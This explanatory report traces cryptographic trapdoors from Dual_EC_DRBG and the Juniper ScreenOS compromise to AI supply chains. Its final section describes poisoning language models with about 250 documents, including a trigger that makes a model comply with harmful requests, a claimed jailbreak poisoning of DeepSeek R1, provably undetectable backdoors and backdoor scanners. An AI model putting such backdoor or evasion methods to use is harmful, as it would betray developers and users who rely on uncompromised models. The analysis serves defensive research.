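A trapdoor that works in theory may be useless in a real product if the product reveals too little output or uses the random numbers in an order that hinders the attack. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, argued this in May 2014. He said he had challenged critics to generate their own elliptic-curve points and recover something in real life, and that nobody had.

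Checkoway and colleagues had published that a month earlier. They attacked TLS, the protocol that protects web pages and much other internet traffic. At the start of a TLS connection, the server sends the visitor 28 random bytes and often a 32-byte session number, all unencrypted. It also generates a secret number used to agree on encryption keys. If all of these come from Dual_EC_DRBG, an eavesdropper with *d* can use the unencrypted values to recover the generator's state and then calculate the secret number.

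Nobody outside the NSA knew the *d* for the official points, so the researchers replaced *P* and *Q* in each library with their own. They first had to work out how the closed-source products from RSA and Microsoft used the generator by examining the finished programs. They timed the attacks on a small research cluster with 16 processors.

| Library and situation | Worst-case time to recover the state |
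|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | About 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, with earlier connections to the same server | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, from one connection | 3 hours 3 minutes |
| OpenSSL with a bug fixed, all extra data known | About 1 second |
| OpenSSL with a bug fixed, exact time in microseconds unknown | 83 minutes |

Small programming decisions account for most of the differences in attack time. The C version of BSAFE saves leftover random bytes for later, so the session number and the 28 random bytes form one continuous stretch of output. The attacker has to guess only the 16 bits that the generator always discards. The Java version reveals just 28 bytes of a 32-byte coordinate, so the attacker has to guess 32 bits, or 65,536 times as many possibilities. OpenSSL mixes in extra data before each request, and each bit of that data the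 attacker doesn't know doubles the attack time.

OpenSSL's certified version could not run Dual_EC_DRBG, because a bug made its self-test fail every time. The government's testing programme had certified it anyway. The researchers fixed the bug to see what would happen if a company had done the same. Microsoft's library ran the generator only if somebody selected it for the whole system.

Most of the attacks cost between a thousandth of a cent and one dollar in electricity. An attacker can record a connection and break it years later. With some types of digital signature, breaking a single connection also reveals the server's long-term signing key, which lets the attacker impersonate the server.

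The experiments show what the holder of *d* could have done, but not how much traffic was exposed. The Java version of BSAFE adds a label to its connections, and a scan of 8 million web servers found the label on only 386. This is a low estimate of how widely BSAFE was used, because the C version the researchers had does not add the label and the scan covered only the standard port for secure web pages. Still, it suggests that the NSA got much less access to ordinary web traffic than it might have hoped.

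### Extended Random

In 2008 Eric Rescorla, a security consultant, and Margaret Salter of the NSA proposed Extended Random, an addition to TLS, with funding from the Department of Defense. It would let the two sides of a connection exchange more public random data. Against a library like BSAFE for Java, the extra data would cut the number of candidates an attacker with *d* had to test from about 2³¹ to 2¹⁵. It would also make attacks possible on versions of the generator with larger curves, for which ordinary TLS reveals far too little data.

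The proposal's stated reason was that the public random values should be at least twice as long as the security level. Bernstein and colleagues could find no benefit in this, since the existing 28 bytes are long enough that a server would practically never repeat a value. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014), a page on a website about the generator, mentions two secondhand explanations: either the NSA wrongly believed that the addition improved security, or it paid for the work to make Dual_EC_DRBG easier to exploit.

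The addition never became a standard, and neither did three similar proposals. RSA wrote code for it anyway. Checkoway and colleagues found that code in BSAFE for Java, disabled by a single setting, and it worked when they enabled it. They had no evidence that RSA had shipped a version with the code enabled, though about one in 77,000 connections in an earlier survey had included a request for the addition.

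### The leaked documents and the withdrawal

The Snowden documents on encryption became public on 5 September 2013. In its budget request for that year, the NSA said it aimed to influence product designs, "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence standards for public-key technology, the branch of cryptography that includes elliptic curves. The request doesn't name Dual_EC_DRBG, but the *New York Times* said other classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness Shumow and Ferguson found.

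Within days NIST advised the public to stop using the generator (Kelsey, 2015). It also reopened the standard for public comment (NIST, 2013). RSA passed the advice on to its customers. In April 2014 NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG from the draft of a revised standard, and in June 2015 it published the final version without the generator. This was nine years after the generator became a standard and almost eight years after Shumow and Ferguson publicly warned about it.

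### How NIST judged itself

NIST asked seven outside experts to review how it develops cryptographic standards. Its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology published their individual reports in July 2014 in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves when it was working on Dual_EC_DRBG. Its staff concentrated on the designs they understood and left this one to the NSA. They told the reviewers that they had kept it unchanged because the Department of Defense was already using it and they thought a backdoor unlikely.

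One employee said that NIST had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, considered this the central mistake. In his view, NIST acted in good faith but "failed to exercise independent judgment". It could have removed all doubt by choosing new points at random in a public ceremony. He argued that the appearance of a possible trapdoor was reason enough to do so, even if the NSA had been honest.

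Felten also thought the route through X9 had contributed. Members of a committee like that often accept a proposal if one participant is determined to have it and the others think it harmless. NIST then copied the committee's result when it should have judged the design for itself. By then, some companies had already built products to the X9 draft, which became an argument against changing anything.

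The committee told NIST to hire more cryptographers and to make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, but NIST's policy is now to acknowledge the NSA's contributions in its standards. NIST (2015) reported that it had also changed its procedures and spending in response to the review.

In February 2015 the NSA's director of research, Michael Wertheimer, commented on the generator in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. He called the agency's failure to drop support for it after 2007 "regrettable" and said that the cost of replacing it in military equipment had not been a good enough reason to keep supporting it. He didn't apologise for the agency's proposing the generator or say whether the agency held *d*. He correctly wrote that experts had studied the trapdoor openly in 2007, but members of the X9 committee had known about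 it two years earlier, and RSA's customers were already using the generator by 2007.

### What is proved and what people infer

The points provably have a trapdoor value, because for any two such points on this curve some number *d* connects them, whether or not anybody knows it. Experiments prove that anyone who knew *d* could break real connections with little computation. Emails and NIST's account establish that the NSA supplied the points and discouraged a method that would have ensured that it did not know *d*.

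Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA kept the number. An honest designer could have generated the points in the way Johnson described and then destroyed the private key. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, but Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another member of the panel, wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had confirmed the Snowden allegations.

George offered an innocent explanation, that the NSA wanted the generator in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow. The reported payment to RSA is hard to reconcile with this, because it would have put the generator into products the NSA did not use. The NSA's own use of the generator is not evidence against a trapdoor, since only the NSA would have been able to exploit it.

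Together, the payment, the budget request and the refusal to choose *Q* openly make the inference strong. But exclusive access depended on everyone continuing to use the NSA's points. Felten warned that a company, or a malicious insider at one, could substitute its own points and gain the same power, which is close to what happened at Juniper.

### GEA-1 and TEA1

Two European standards from the 1990s had weaknesses that did not involve a trapdoor value. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) was responsible for both and kept their algorithms secret.

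GEA-1 encrypted mobile data on second-generation phone networks. It had a 64-bit key and combined three shift registers of 31, 32 and 33 cells. In 2021 Christof Beierle and colleagues obtained the design and found that the key could put the 31-cell and 33-cell registers into only 2⁴⁰ of their 2⁶⁴ possible combinations. An attacker could list every state of the 32-cell register in a table, then run through the 2⁴⁰ combinations and look for a match. This made GEA-1 about as hard to break as a cipher with a 40-bit key.

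The researchers generated a million random designs of the same kind and found none nearly as weak, so the weakness was almost certainly deliberate. ETSI then acknowledged that export rules had limited GEA-1's strength. Phone makers were supposed to stop including the cipher starting in 2013, but the researchers found it in several later models.

TEA1 is one of the ciphers for TETRA, a radio system that police forces, railways and power grid operators use in many countries. Customers got an 80-bit key. In 2023 the Dutch company Midnight Blue extracted the secret algorithm from a radio and found a step that shrinks the key to 32 bits. That leaves about 4 billion possible keys, and an ordinary computer can try them all in minutes. ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and again pointed to export controls.

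As with Crypto AG's ciphers, anyone who learned how GEA-1 or TEA1 worked could exploit the weakness. Later in 2023, ETSI agreed to publish the TETRA algorithms, 28 years after the standard's first version.

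## Juniper: how outsiders took over a built-in weakness

Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008. In 2012, intruders broke into the company and replaced the constant *Q* with one of their own. The firewalls also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections that let, say, two offices exchange data over the public internet. Anyone who knew the trapdoor value for the new *Q* could decrypt many of those connections just by listening. Juniper's customers included major banks, nine of the world's top ten telecommunications companies and the US Department of Defense.

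### A second generator that never ran

In October 2013, after NIST had advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, Juniper published a short article acknowledging that ScreenOS, the operating system of the NetScreen devices, used the generator. Juniper said two safeguards made this harmless: ScreenOS had its own *Q* in place of the NSA's, and it used the output only to feed a second generator, X9.31, which made the random numbers for the rest of the system.

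Using a different *Q* helps only if nobody knows the trapdoor value for it. Juniper could have proved this by deriving *Q* from a hash, but it has never shown that it did. The second generator, X9.31, should have protected customers either way, because the trapdoor works only on raw output from Dual_EC_DRBG and X9.31 scrambles that output with a cipher.

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, found that X9.31 never ran on a device with default settings. ScreenOS makes random numbers 32 bytes at a time, in these steps:

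1. The main routine sets a counter to 0.
2. It calls another routine, which puts 32 bytes from Dual_EC_DRBG into a storage area and copies them to X9.31 as new starting values. This routine uses the same counter and leaves it at 32.
3. The main routine is now supposed to run X9.31 four times, each time replacing 8 of the stored bytes, for as long as the counter is below 32.
4. The counter is already at 32, so the main routine skips X9.31 and hands out the bytes in the storage area. These are still the raw output of Dual_EC_DRBG.

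ScreenOS 6.1, the previous version, did not have this problem because the counter belonged to the main routine alone. The error is hard to see because neither routine looks wrong on its own. Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug there missed it until one of them, Willem Pinckaers, spotted the shared counter. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS for government use also failed to notice that X9.31 never ran.

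### What the opening messages revealed

When two devices set up a VPN connection, each sends the other an unencrypted random number called a nonce. An eavesdropper needs at least 26 bytes from a single output of Dual_EC_DRBG to use the trapdoor. ScreenOS 6.1 sent 20-byte nonces, as most VPN devices do, but version 6.2 sent 32 bytes. The first 30 bytes were one complete output, and the last two came from the next output, so an eavesdropper could use them to check a guess.

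The order in which the firewall generates its random numbers also matters, because the trapdoor reveals later outputs but not earlier ones. Version 6.2 began generating nonces in advance and replenished its supply of them before its supply of encryption keys. As a result, the nonce in most connections was generated before the key, so an eavesdropper could use the trapdoor to decrypt a connection from a recording of that connection alone.

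| | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 (October 2008) | What the change gave an eavesdropper with the trapdoor value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new starting values for X9.31 | Physical randomness, every 10,000 calls | Dual_EC_DRBG, on every call | A generator with a trapdoor |
| Counter | Used by one routine | Shared by two routines | Raw output |
| Nonce length | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | Enough output to find the state |
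| Nonces made in advance | No | Yes | Decryption from a single connection |

### Decrypting a connection

The two sides of a VPN connection agree on encryption keys without sending them. Each picks a private number, calculates a public value from it and sends only the public value. When each side combines its own private number with the other's public value, both get the same shared secret. An eavesdropper needs just one of the private numbers, and the firewall took its own from Dual_EC_DRBG. The eavesdropper can therefore:

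1. Use the trapdoor value to work out the generator's possible states from the first 30 bytes of the firewall's nonce. Usually only one to three of them also predict the last two bytes correctly.
2. Run the generator forward from each of these states to get the firewall's private number. The right one produces the public value that the firewall actually sent.
3. Combine that number with the other side's public value to get the shared secret, and from it the keys that protect the next set-up messages.
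4. Decrypt those messages. If they contain another key exchange, keep running the generator forward to get the new private number.
5. Calculate the keys for the traffic itself and read it.

Some settings protected against this attack. The older version of the VPN protocol has an option to encrypt the nonces, which stops it. That version can also mix a password that both sides already know into the keys, so a strong password kept the connection safe. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues note in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that people often choose weak passwords, and that one VPN company told its customers to use "vpnserver". The newer version of the protocol does not mix the password into the keys, so it lacked this protection.

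Another bug made the devices easy to recognise. Because of a mistake in handling zeros, the first and thirty-first bytes of a nonce were never zero. An ordinary generator would produce 500 nonces without a zero in either place only about 2 percent of the time. An eavesdropper who saw this pattern could identify a Juniper device, but not whose *Q* it contained.

### The new constant

Intruders needed only two changes to take over the weakness. They changed *Q* before Juniper released ScreenOS 6.3.0r12 in August 2012 and 6.2.0r15 that September, and they changed the expected answer in a self-test that runs the generator from a fixed starting point. Without the second change, the devices would have reported an error.

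They left *P* unchanged. In the modulo-23 example, *P* is 10, the original *Q* is 5 and the trapdoor value is 3, because 5³ leaves a remainder of 10. Intruders who want 7 as their own trapdoor value need a *Q* whose seventh power leaves 10. Raising a number to the 19th power and then to the 7th gives back the original number, so they can find this *Q* by raising *P* to the 19th power. 10¹⁹ leaves 21, so they replace the original *Q* with 21.

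Say the state is 7 again.

- The output is 21⁷, which leaves 10.
- The next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14, as it did before the change.
- The intruders see the 10 and raise it to the power 7, which gives them 14.
- Anyone who still uses the old trapdoor value cubes the 10 and gets 11, which is wrong.

(The output equals *P* here only because the state and the new trapdoor value both happen to be 7.) From state 14, the generator outputs 8 and moves to state 12. The intruders calculate 8⁷ and get 12, while the old trapdoor value gives 6, so the trapdoor now works for the intruders and not for anyone with the old value.

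The numbers a device produced looked just as random after the change, so customers could not have detected it by testing. The intruders' constant stayed in ScreenOS for more than three years. Juniper was already shipping it in October 2013, when the company assured customers that it used its own *Q*.

### The master password

The intruders' other known change was much cruder. They added a fixed password that gave full control of a firewall to anyone who typed it with any username. Rapid7's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015) explains that the password resembled the many pieces of text that programmers leave in code to help them find errors, presumably so that anyone reading the code would overlook it.

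The password first appeared in version 6.3.0r17, which Juniper probably released in May or June 2014. Juniper was still developing that version on 16 May, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Juniper ScreenOS is vulnerable to a denial of service* (2014), and the security company Tenable was recommending it by 27 June, in *Juniper ScreenOS 6.3 < 6.3.0r17 IPv6 Packet DoS* (2014). The password therefore lasted about 18 months. Checkoway and colleagues date the version to April 2013 and Rapid7 suggests late 2013, but both dates are probably too early.

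### How both changes came out

Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS. In *Important Announcement about ScreenOS*, Worrall (2015) wrote that the company had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws, but he did not say what the code was or how it got there.

Juniper released repaired versions the same day, which let outsiders compare them with the old ones. An employee of the Dutch security company Fox-IT said it took six hours to find the password. At the time, around 26,000 NetScreen devices were accepting remote logins from the internet. In October 2025 the US government added the password flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, according to *CVE-2015-7755*, the flaw's entry in the federal database NVD.

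The constant took a little longer to explain. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), a blog post by the cryptographer Adam Langley, records how researchers worked it out on Twitter. They saw that one long number had changed and the numbers just before it described a standard elliptic curve. The researcher Ralf-Philipp Weinmann then found a nearby error message that mentioned a random-number generator based on elliptic curves. Someone soon found Juniper's 2013 article.

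Juniper's first repair put the company's original *Q* back but kept Dual_EC_DRBG and the error that skipped X9.31. If anyone knew the trapdoor value for the original *Q*, the repair restored their access. Juniper agreed to remove the generator only after press coverage of the researchers' findings, and it finished removing it in a version released in April 2016.

### Rebuilding the history from finished programs

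Juniper's source code is private, so Checkoway and colleagues worked from the finished software. They studied dozens of ScreenOS versions from nearly a decade, translating the relevant parts back into code a programmer can read. This let them date the weakness to 2008, four years before the intruders' change.

To show that the attack worked in practice, the researchers bought a Juniper firewall and installed a version of ScreenOS with a *Q* for which they knew the trapdoor value. They also altered the self-test, as the intruders had done. The device had no certificate for checking digital signatures, so it accepted the altered software. The researchers set up three kinds of VPN connection and decrypted each one from its own recorded traffic. One of the three also required the shared password, which they knew because they had chosen it. A real eavesdropper would have had to guess it.

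The experiment does not show that anyone decrypted customers' traffic, and listening leaves no trace on the firewall. The researchers also could not tell how Juniper had made its original *Q*, because a *Q* with a known trapdoor value looks exactly like one without.

Nor could they establish whether Juniper had made its devices vulnerable on purpose. As far as they know, Juniper's own engineers made the changes of 2008. Four of those changes were necessary for the attack, and all four arrived in the same release. The researchers knew of no cryptographic benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes. Longer public random values are also what the Extended Random proposal would have given TLS, and it dates from the same year. (Eric Rescorla, who co-wrote that proposal, is one of the authors of the Juniper study.)

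Each change also has a possible innocent explanation. Dual_EC_DRBG took about 125 times as long as X9.31 in the researchers' test, so preparing nonces in advance would have kept it from slowing down new connections. The nonce length may have been changed to match the generator's output, which went from 20 bytes at a time in version 6.1 to 32 in version 6.2. Programmers often make mistakes with shared counters. It's harder to explain why Juniper wanted such a slow generator when X9.31 was already there and the company never sought government certification for Dual_EC_DRBG. The 2016 paper attributes the weakness to a mixture of deliberate design decisions, accidents and oversights. Emails and change records from 2008 might show why the changes were made, but Juniper has not released any.

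### Who changed the constant

OODA Loop's *Researchers Solve Juniper Backdoor Mystery; Signs Point to NSA* quotes an early news report that named the NSA, Britain, Israel, Russia and China as possible culprits. Unnamed American officials said they did not think US intelligence was responsible.

In June 2020, 16 members of Congress led by Senator Ron Wyden asked Juniper what its investigation had found. They also asked why the company had chosen a different *Q* and who had generated it, according to Law Street Media's *Congress Questions Juniper Networks About Firewall Vulnerability*. Juniper Networks (2020) replied that a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" had gained the ability to read and change the ScreenOS source code. The company did not name a country, and its letter does not mention *Q*.

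The NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report about the incident, but later said it could not find the report. The FBI also investigated but had published no findings by the time of the lawmakers' letter, as SiliconANGLE noted.

The most detailed account is Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), which attributes both changes to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. According to Bloomberg, Juniper discovered in 2012 that hackers had stolen ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. Without Juniper realising, they soon came back, reached a server where the company prepared new versions of ScreenOS, and changed *Q*. They returned in 2014 to add the password. Juniper detected intrusions in both years but took them for separate attempts to steal trade secrets.

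Bloomberg's evidence for this comes from an internal Juniper document and two people involved in the company's investigation. Nobody has published the document or the technical evidence behind it, so outsiders can't check the link to APT 5. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. But Bloomberg's account agrees with what Juniper told Congress, and nobody has publicly offered better evidence for another culprit.

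Bloomberg also reported that Juniper adopted the generator because the Department of Defense had made it a condition for some future contracts, according to a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees. Some engineers were worried because they knew Microsoft researchers had publicly warned of a possible backdoor. SecurityWeek says Juniper attributed the decision to a request from a customer, which it did not name. The Department of Defense declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper.

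Even if this is true, it does not show that the Pentagon wanted to spy on Juniper's customers. The department may have wanted the generator for its own networks, and it approved ScreenOS 6.2 and 6.3 for them. A trapdoor value for the NSA's points also would not have worked on Juniper's firewalls, because they used a different *Q*. The NSA would have needed the trapdoor value for Juniper's *Q*, and there is no public evidence that it had it.

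### Could anyone keep such a weakness to themselves?

Dual_EC_DRBG did provide exclusive access in one respect, since nobody is known to have calculated a trapdoor value from *P* and *Q*. To read Juniper's VPN traffic, the intruders had to break into the company and install their own *Q*. The master password, by contrast, was public within days of the announcement.

A defender of exclusive access can add that intruders who could rewrite ScreenOS could have damaged any product. They did not need Dual_EC_DRBG to add the password. Juniper likewise said in its letter to Congress that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided by" the generator.

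Matthew Green, a cryptographer who worked on the Juniper study, had already answered this argument on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He wrote that the intruders could build their backdoor on top of the existing one because someone else had done all the hard work. In ScreenOS 6.1, they would have had to add a slow new generator, get its raw output past X9.31 and lengthen the nonces. A reviewer might have questioned any of that new code. In ScreenOS 6.2, they only had to replace one meaningless-looking number with another and adjust the self-test.

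Juniper's statement may be right about how the intruders got in, but Green's argument about what they could do once inside is convincing. It's less clear how much the existing weakness helped them stay hidden from Juniper, because the password was new code and also went unnoticed until the review that found the constant. The constant's clearer advantages were that it let them read traffic without logging in to any firewall and that no other attacker could use it.

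Someone who plants such a weakness could try to guard it, for instance by checking the constant in every new release. But the person checking must know that the constant matters, and people running a secret operation tell as few others as possible. The planter might also notice when decryption stops working. If anyone had been using the trapdoor value for Juniper's original *Q*, they would have started losing access in 2012 as customers updated their firewalls. Juniper apparently received no warning, perhaps because nobody had the value, or because whoever had it could not tell the company without admitting they had it.

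Checkoway and colleagues apply the case to "exceptional access", the proposal that encrypted products should let the police in with a court order. The debate over that proposal has mostly been about whether the authorities could keep their key from thieves. At Juniper, the intruders took over the weakness without needing to steal a key. The researchers want anyone who proposes an exceptional access system to prove that intruders could not take it over in the same way.

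## Standards, shared data and exclusive triggers in AI

Dual_EC_DRBG spread because many companies could build one published design into their products. To do the same in AI, a state would need something that many developers copy, and a way to stop others from using the weakness. AI developers share a great deal, but nothing they share works quite like the points *P* and *Q*.

### Standards without constants

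Formal AI standards give a government little to rig because they mostly describe processes, such as how a company should assess risks, keep records and assign responsibility. NIST's guidance on AI is similar. A government could weaken such a document by leaving out a test that would catch planted behaviour, but this would help everyone who plants something and would not give anyone exclusive access.

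For tampering, there may be no standard to weaken. Banerjee and Aarne write that no framework maps the threats to a model's integrity or defines levels of security against them, and they want NIST to create voluntary frameworks that do. If NIST does, outsiders should ask who proposed each test, as NIST's own staff should have done with *Q*.

### What developers do copy

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run a system, including data, weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. It warns that tampering with the supply chain can create common-mode risk, where otherwise independent organisations could fail for the same reason.

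| What developers share | How one change spreads | What limits the person who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standards | Companies follow the same procedures | The procedures contain no secret number |
| Public web data | Many developers collect the same pages | The developers decide what to collect and filter out |
| Open models | Other companies adapt them and build products on them | Anyone can examine the weights, and more training may change them |
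| Software libraries | Many training programs run the same code | Other programmers can often read the code |

In practice, the closest thing to a standard in AI is an open model, because training from scratch is so expensive that many companies start from a model someone else has published. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) points out that this favours attackers, since one compromised model can affect many downstream users. The company that publishes the model already controls it, whereas an outsider would first have to break in.

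Attackers can tamper with libraries as they can with any other software. Microsoft recommends malware scanners as a first defence against malicious code in model files, but these scanners cannot detect behaviour that a model has learned.

### The 250-document study

Anyone can add to the public web. Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of its training data, such as 0.1 percent. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they learn from more data.

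Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Each was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, except some of the smaller ones, which got half or twice as many. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained every combination three times.

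The attack planted a simple behaviour: the model should write gibberish after a certain phrase and normally otherwise. This failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's data. Under the 0.1 percent assumption, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

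The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other experiments. In one, a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German. In the other, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. A hundred times as much clean data made little difference.

Getting enough text into the data also looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that worked on the 13-billion-parameter models.

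None of this shows that 250 documents would be enough to poison a leading commercial model. Such models are much larger than the largest one tested, which had 13 billion parameters. Their developers also filter the data, whereas the researchers put their documents straight into the training set. The researchers did not test whether a behaviour planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training. Banerjee and Aarne say the study suggests that a small number of samples can poison models of any size, but that claim goes well beyond the sizes tested.

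The gibberish would also be of little use to a spy. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training, and they do not know whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples. A secret loyalty might, because the model would have to serve someone's interests in situations the examples did not cover. But a large model already contains information about who the major governments are and roughly what they want, so the examples would not have to supply that.

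### The DeepSeek case

In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have poisoned DeepSeek's R1 model in this way, by putting text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used for training. The text supposedly gave users a way around the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne present this as fact, but the source they cite is an article that Pliny co-wrote.

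To confirm the story, someone would have to find the text in DeepSeek's training data and, ideally, compare R1 with a version trained without it. R1's rule-breaking is weak evidence, because CAISI found in tests that a common jailbreak usually worked on a DeepSeek model anyway.

### Cheap to try, hard to aim

An attacker who poisons public data avoids most of the work the NSA had to do to get its generator into products. The attacker doesn't have to go through a standards committee, sign a contract with a company like RSA or get help from an employee.

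But whoever posts the text gives up most of the control. They cannot choose which developers collect it, and they may poison a model that their own government uses. They also cannot test the finished model before its release or fix a trigger that does not work. Crypto AG's owners, by contrast, could check a cipher before selling it and replace it if a customer complained.

The text also stays public. If it contains the trigger, anyone who finds it can try the trigger too, perhaps years later in an archived copy.

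### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

This makes an ordinary trigger more like the master password in Juniper's firewalls than like *d*, the trapdoor value in Dual_EC_DRBG. Cryptographers have studied whether a model can contain something closer to *d*.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that here sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

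The classifier *h* answers 1 or −1. Anyone with the key can turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ for which *h*(*x*′) = −*h*(*x*). The backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient program can tell *h* from an honestly trained classifier noticeably better than by guessing.

One of their proofs covers any classifier, as long as the bank can only send it inputs and see the answers. The backdoor responds to a valid digital signature, which only someone with the key can produce. Even a person who has seen many altered applications cannot make a new one that works. The proof assumes only that some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse, as almost all cryptography does. But the design does not hide the part that checks signatures, so a bank that could read the weights might notice it.

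Another proof more closely resembles the case of Dual_EC_DRBG. It concerns a learning method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer of a network consists of random numbers that never change, and only the next layer learns. The company uses the bank's own data and follows the method exactly, except that it replaces the random numbers with ones that look ordinary but contain a pattern it knows.

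No efficient program can detect this, even with access to the training data and all the weights. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.

The bank could check every step of the training and find nothing wrong unless it also checked where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the bank could supply the numbers itself, or several servers could generate them together, in which case one honest server would be enough. Edward Felten's idea of choosing new points for NIST's generator in a public ceremony would have worked for the same reason.

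Developers usually get their random starting values from a shared software library. It is probably the closest thing in AI to a rigged standard, because many developers use it and nobody can tell by looking at the numbers whether they were rigged. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues does not extend to large language models, whose starting values keep changing throughout training. They left open whether a pattern hidden in those values could survive.

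### Hidden, exclusive or both

The backdoor in the random numbers is hard to detect but easy to copy. Its key is one fixed change that works on every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Using the backdoor can therefore reveal the key. An eavesdropper with *d* avoids this risk because they only have to listen.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a worse problem for the company, which is that outsiders without a key can get stronger results than the key gives. Only the key holder could use the signature backdoor, but anyone who could read the weights could detect it. The backdoor in the random numbers was hidden even from someone who could read the weights, but using it didn't require the key.

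Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be both for one family of networks. Adding their key to an input produces a new input that may look quite different, but the network's output barely changes. This could make a security system treat two different things as the same.

The measure of the backdoor's strength is the smallest difference in output that an outsider can achieve between two inputs, divided by the largest difference that the key's holder ever gets. A ratio above 1 means that the key gives its holder an advantage over everyone else.

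If the first layer reduces *n* numbers to *m*, the main term in this ratio is 2 to the power *n*/*m*. When *n* is 100 times *m*, that term is about 10³⁰, though other factors reduce the ratio. With *n* still 100 times *m*, and ignoring some smaller factors, even a detector with unlimited computing power would correctly judge whether a network had the backdoor about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

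The proof needs a first layer of fixed random numbers, and later layers that neither exaggerate nor flatten differences too much. Large language models are not normally built this way. However, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extends undetectable backdoors to language models. For neural networks, it relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that reading it reveals almost nothing about how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues call such constructions far from practical and note that even an honest model would have to contain scrambled circuits.

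### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

One of their examples is a program that adds and subtracts but gets 15 percent of its sums wrong, scattered at random. Say it works modulo 100, and a user wants to know 20 + 30 but does not trust the program with that sum. The user picks a random number, such as 57, and asks for:

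- 20 + 57, which is 77
- 30 − 57, which is 73 modulo 100
- 77 + 73, which is 50 modulo 100.

The user now has the answer without asking for 20 + 30. All three steps are right about 61 percent of the time. If the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common result will almost certainly be correct.

The same approach works on a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. For example, if they lie close to a straight-line relationship, the user can ask about two random points in line with the suspicious one and work out from those what the answer should be. The paper also has proofs for polynomials and some other functions, including shallow decision trees. These methods don't need access to the weights, but they do need such a rule, and nobody has one for what a chatbot should write.

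Defences against backdoors also have theoretical limits. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a formal version of the problem with a randomly chosen trigger. They proved that efficient defence is impossible for families of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. Large neural networks can in principle compute such functions, so no general method is likely to work on every network, though a particular backdoor may still be easy to find.

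### Microsoft's scanner

The backdoors that researchers normally put into language models use no cryptography, and they leave traces. In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that looks for these traces in open models. It does not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. As Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it, the scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models turned out to repeat poisoned examples especially readily.
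2. It looks for fragments of text that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. It tries the fragments in front of ordinary questions and ranks them by three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.
4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates sharply changes the model's behaviour.

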